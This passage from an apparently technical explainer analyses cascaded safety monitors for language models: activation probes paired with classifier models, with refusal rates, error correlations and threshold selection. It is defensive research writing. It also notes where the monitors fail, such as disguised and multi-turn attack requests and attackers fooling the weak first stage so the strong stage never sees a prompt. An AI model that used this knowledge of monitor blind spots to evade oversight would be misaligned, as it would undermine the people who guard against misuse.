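The 0.05% figure comes from December 2025, when the team ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The paper compares it with 0.38% for the system published in 2025. That comparison makes the new system look somewhat better than it should. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals, and the team's rebuilt version of the previous generation refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Most of the fall therefore seems to have come before the cascade. The probe-based system also refused slightly more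 than the two-classifier cascade it replaced.

A refusal rate also includes both correct refusals and false alarms. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts every refused query. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, a fifth of the refusals would be correct and the false-alarm rate would be about 0.04%. The share of attacks in real traffic is unknown, so 0.05% is best read as an upper limit on false alarms as a share of all queries.

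The second stage prevents the refusal of most harmless queries that the first stage escalates. The first stage escalated 5.5% of traffic and the second refused 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 escalated queries.

### Two thresholds on Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built a cascade that lets the probe decide the clear cases in both directions. It looks for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. For a probe score *s* and two thresholds *a* and *b*, the rule is:

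- If *s* ≤ *a*, treat the prompt as harmless.
- If *a* < *s* < *b*, ask a language model to decide.
- If *s* ≥ *b*, treat the prompt as harmful.

The probe reads one layer halfway through the network. It takes weighted averages over sliding windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so that short harmful passages aren't diluted. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier and with a simple linear probe that averages over the whole prompt.

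| | Flash | Selected probe | Simple probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Harmless security prompts flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Very long harmless prompts flagged | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Plain attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Requests inside very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Requests spread over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
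| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Newly written disguised requests missed | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

The selected probe did better than Flash on known jailbreaks and harmless security questions, but worse on disguised requests and long conversations. Neither is accurate enough to refuse prompts on its own in a large service, where wrongly refusing even 0.3% of ordinary prompts would affect many people.

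The team compared methods by a weighted average of their error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%, and the selected probe had 2.64%. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than Flash alone.

The paper also says that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. By the cost formula, sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much, and a fiftieth corresponds to sending 2%, so the 8% and one-fiftieth figures probably describe different thresholds. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the team drew the cost curves by trying many thresholds on the test data. The results are therefore good evidence that a cascade can match Flash at a small fraction of the cost, but weak evidence that it is more accurate.

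This cascade reads only prompts, so any warning it gives comes before the first token of the response. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether it could flag a response partway through.

### Sending the uncertain cases onward

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had already combined a probe with language models to find conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. These conversations are often legitimate, so detecting them is different from detecting harmful output. The probe read activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

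The team ranked all cases by probe score and had a language model score the *k*% closest to the median. The final score for those cases was the average of the two scores. The other cases kept their probe score.

Sending only the probe's least certain cases to a language model usually performed as well as using the language model alone, with a third to half of the compute. For example, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model did as well judging the 40% of cases on which the probe was least certain as it did judging every case. Even language models that were worse than the probe improved the result. But no cascade did better than the strongest model, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, used alone.

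At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that most of these monitors should not act on users directly, but that a probe could work well as a first stage with a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40%. For example, the probe wrongly flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit because of the word "emergency". A language model could probably recognize many such cases as harmless.

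The median rule relies on half of the test data being high-stakes, which puts the median near the boundary between the two groups, where the probe's classifications are least certain. If only one case in 1,000 were high-stakes, the median would fall in the middle of the ordinary cases, and the rule would send the language model cases that the probe already classifies correctly. A service where harm is rare should instead use a score threshold to choose which cases to escalate.

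### Why different errors combine well

The cascade's false-alarm rate is the product of the two stages' rates only if their errors are independent. Suppose the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second, run on all traffic, flags 0.5%. With independent errors, the cascade flags 0.025%. If the first stage also flags every harmless exchange that the second flags, the cascade still flags 0.5%, and the first stage saves computation but doesn't prevent any false alarms.

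*Agentic Security* (2026) makes the same argument with likelihood ratios, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The ratios of independent stages multiply, but a second stage that repeats all of the first stage's mistakes adds nothing. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts for the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs, and recommends a second stage that comes from another provider or uses another kind of evidence.

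A probe paired with a text classifier fits the second recommendation. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier blocked many more attacks than either did alone, whereas averaging the scores of the two classifiers helped only a little. The team chose the weights for averaging using the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well.

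Suppose two detectors each catch half of harmful exchanges at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and their scores follow bell curves with equal spread. The table shows how the correlation between the detectors affects the share of harmful exchanges that their average score catches at the same false-alarm rate.

| Correlation within each class | Harmful exchanges caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 68% |
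| 0.9 | 53% |

In production, Anthropic's system combines the two scores for every escalated exchange:

final score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

If the probe's score is 1 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is −0.8. The probe's score has slightly more weight, but a large classifier score of the opposite sign can still outweigh it. Combining the scores uses more information than requiring both to cross a threshold, because a very high score from one detector can make up for a borderline score from the other.

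A cascade can be more accurate than its strongest detector, even without averaging the detectors' outputs, if their errors are unrelated. An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found this at some low first-stage thresholds. The first stage removed many harmless prompts that the stronger classifier would have flagged, but few harmful ones. The study warns that this may not hold against attackers, because someone who learns to make the weak detector confident that a prompt is safe doesn't have to fool the strong one.

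### Choosing the thresholds

A cascade like Anthropic's needs an escalation threshold for the first stage and an alarm threshold for the final score. A developer can choose them together:

1. Set a target for the final detection rate, a limit on false alarms and a limit on cost.
2. Run both stages on every validation case, including those the first stage would not escalate.
3. For each possible escalation threshold, record the share of ordinary traffic escalated and the share of harmful cases kept. Drop any threshold that already misses the detection target or costs too much.
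4. For each remaining one, find the lowest alarm threshold that keeps false alarms within the limit, and record the final detection rate.
5. Take the cheapest pair that meets the target and check it on new data.

The invented results below assume a nearly free probe and a limit of 0.05% on false alarms.

| Traffic escalated | Harmful cases escalated | Harmful cases finally caught | Cost relative to second stage on everything |
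|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 85% | 1% |
| 5% | 97% | 92% | 5% |
| 20% | 99.5% | 93% | 20% |

With a target of 90%, the developer would escalate 5%. Escalating 20% uses the second stage four times as often and catches one more harmful case in 100. The gain is small partly because the second stage receives more harmless cases, so it needs a stricter alarm threshold to stay within the same limit.

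Kramár and colleagues give a way to choose the probe's lower and upper thresholds for a design like the one on Gemini. At first, every validation case goes to the language model. The probe then takes over some cases in steps, classifying those at the bottom of its ranking as harmless and those at the top as harmful. Each step takes cases from the end that adds less error per call saved. For example, suppose a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, and using the probe adds one miss on the lowest 1,000 cases or 40 false alarms on the highest 1,000. The lowest 1,000 go first, because they add 10 units of error instead of 40. Sometimes the error even falls, because the probe correctly classifies cases that the language model gets wrong.

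When harm is rare and an alarm means refusal, it is seldom worth adding an upper threshold above which exchanges are refused without running the second stage. If a service escalates 5% of its traffic, automatically refusing the highest-scoring 0.1% would save only 2% of its second-stage calls. With one harmful exchange in 10,000, at least nine in ten of those refusals would be wrong.

The first stage's misses are the hardest part of a cascade to check during use. Suppose a service has a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and the first stage escalates 5% of traffic and misses three harmful exchanges. Sending 1,000 random unescalated exchanges to the second stage every day would find a miss about once every ten months. Sampling just below the escalation threshold may find more, but a well-designed attack could score far below it. Developers therefore also need testers who try to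 fool the first stage specifically.

### A lens as one of the stages

No published cascade appears to use a vocabulary lens as a stage. In their reviews of earlier work, Cunningham and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues mention probes, language-model classifiers, human review and a topic filter that OpenAI uses to decide which exchanges to examine more closely, but neither group mentions a lens.

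Cost is not the obstacle, because scoring one watched word takes about as much computation as a linear probe. One way to use a lens would be to run it beside the probe and escalate an exchange if either flags it. If the probe caught 95% of harmful exchanges, the lens caught 40%, and their misses were independent, together they would catch

1 − 0.05 × 0.60 = 97%

If the lens also added two percentage points to a 5% escalation rate, the second stage would run 40% more often. A fair comparison would therefore use a probe whose threshold is low enough to escalate 7% by itself. If that probe also catches 97%, the lens provides no benefit.

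The lens and the probe are unlikely to miss harmful outputs independently, because they read the same activations, and decoding those activations seldom improved detection in the prompt-injection tests by Belrose and colleagues. A lens might be more useful after the probe raises an alarm, when it could show a reviewer decoded words such as "poison" and "dose".
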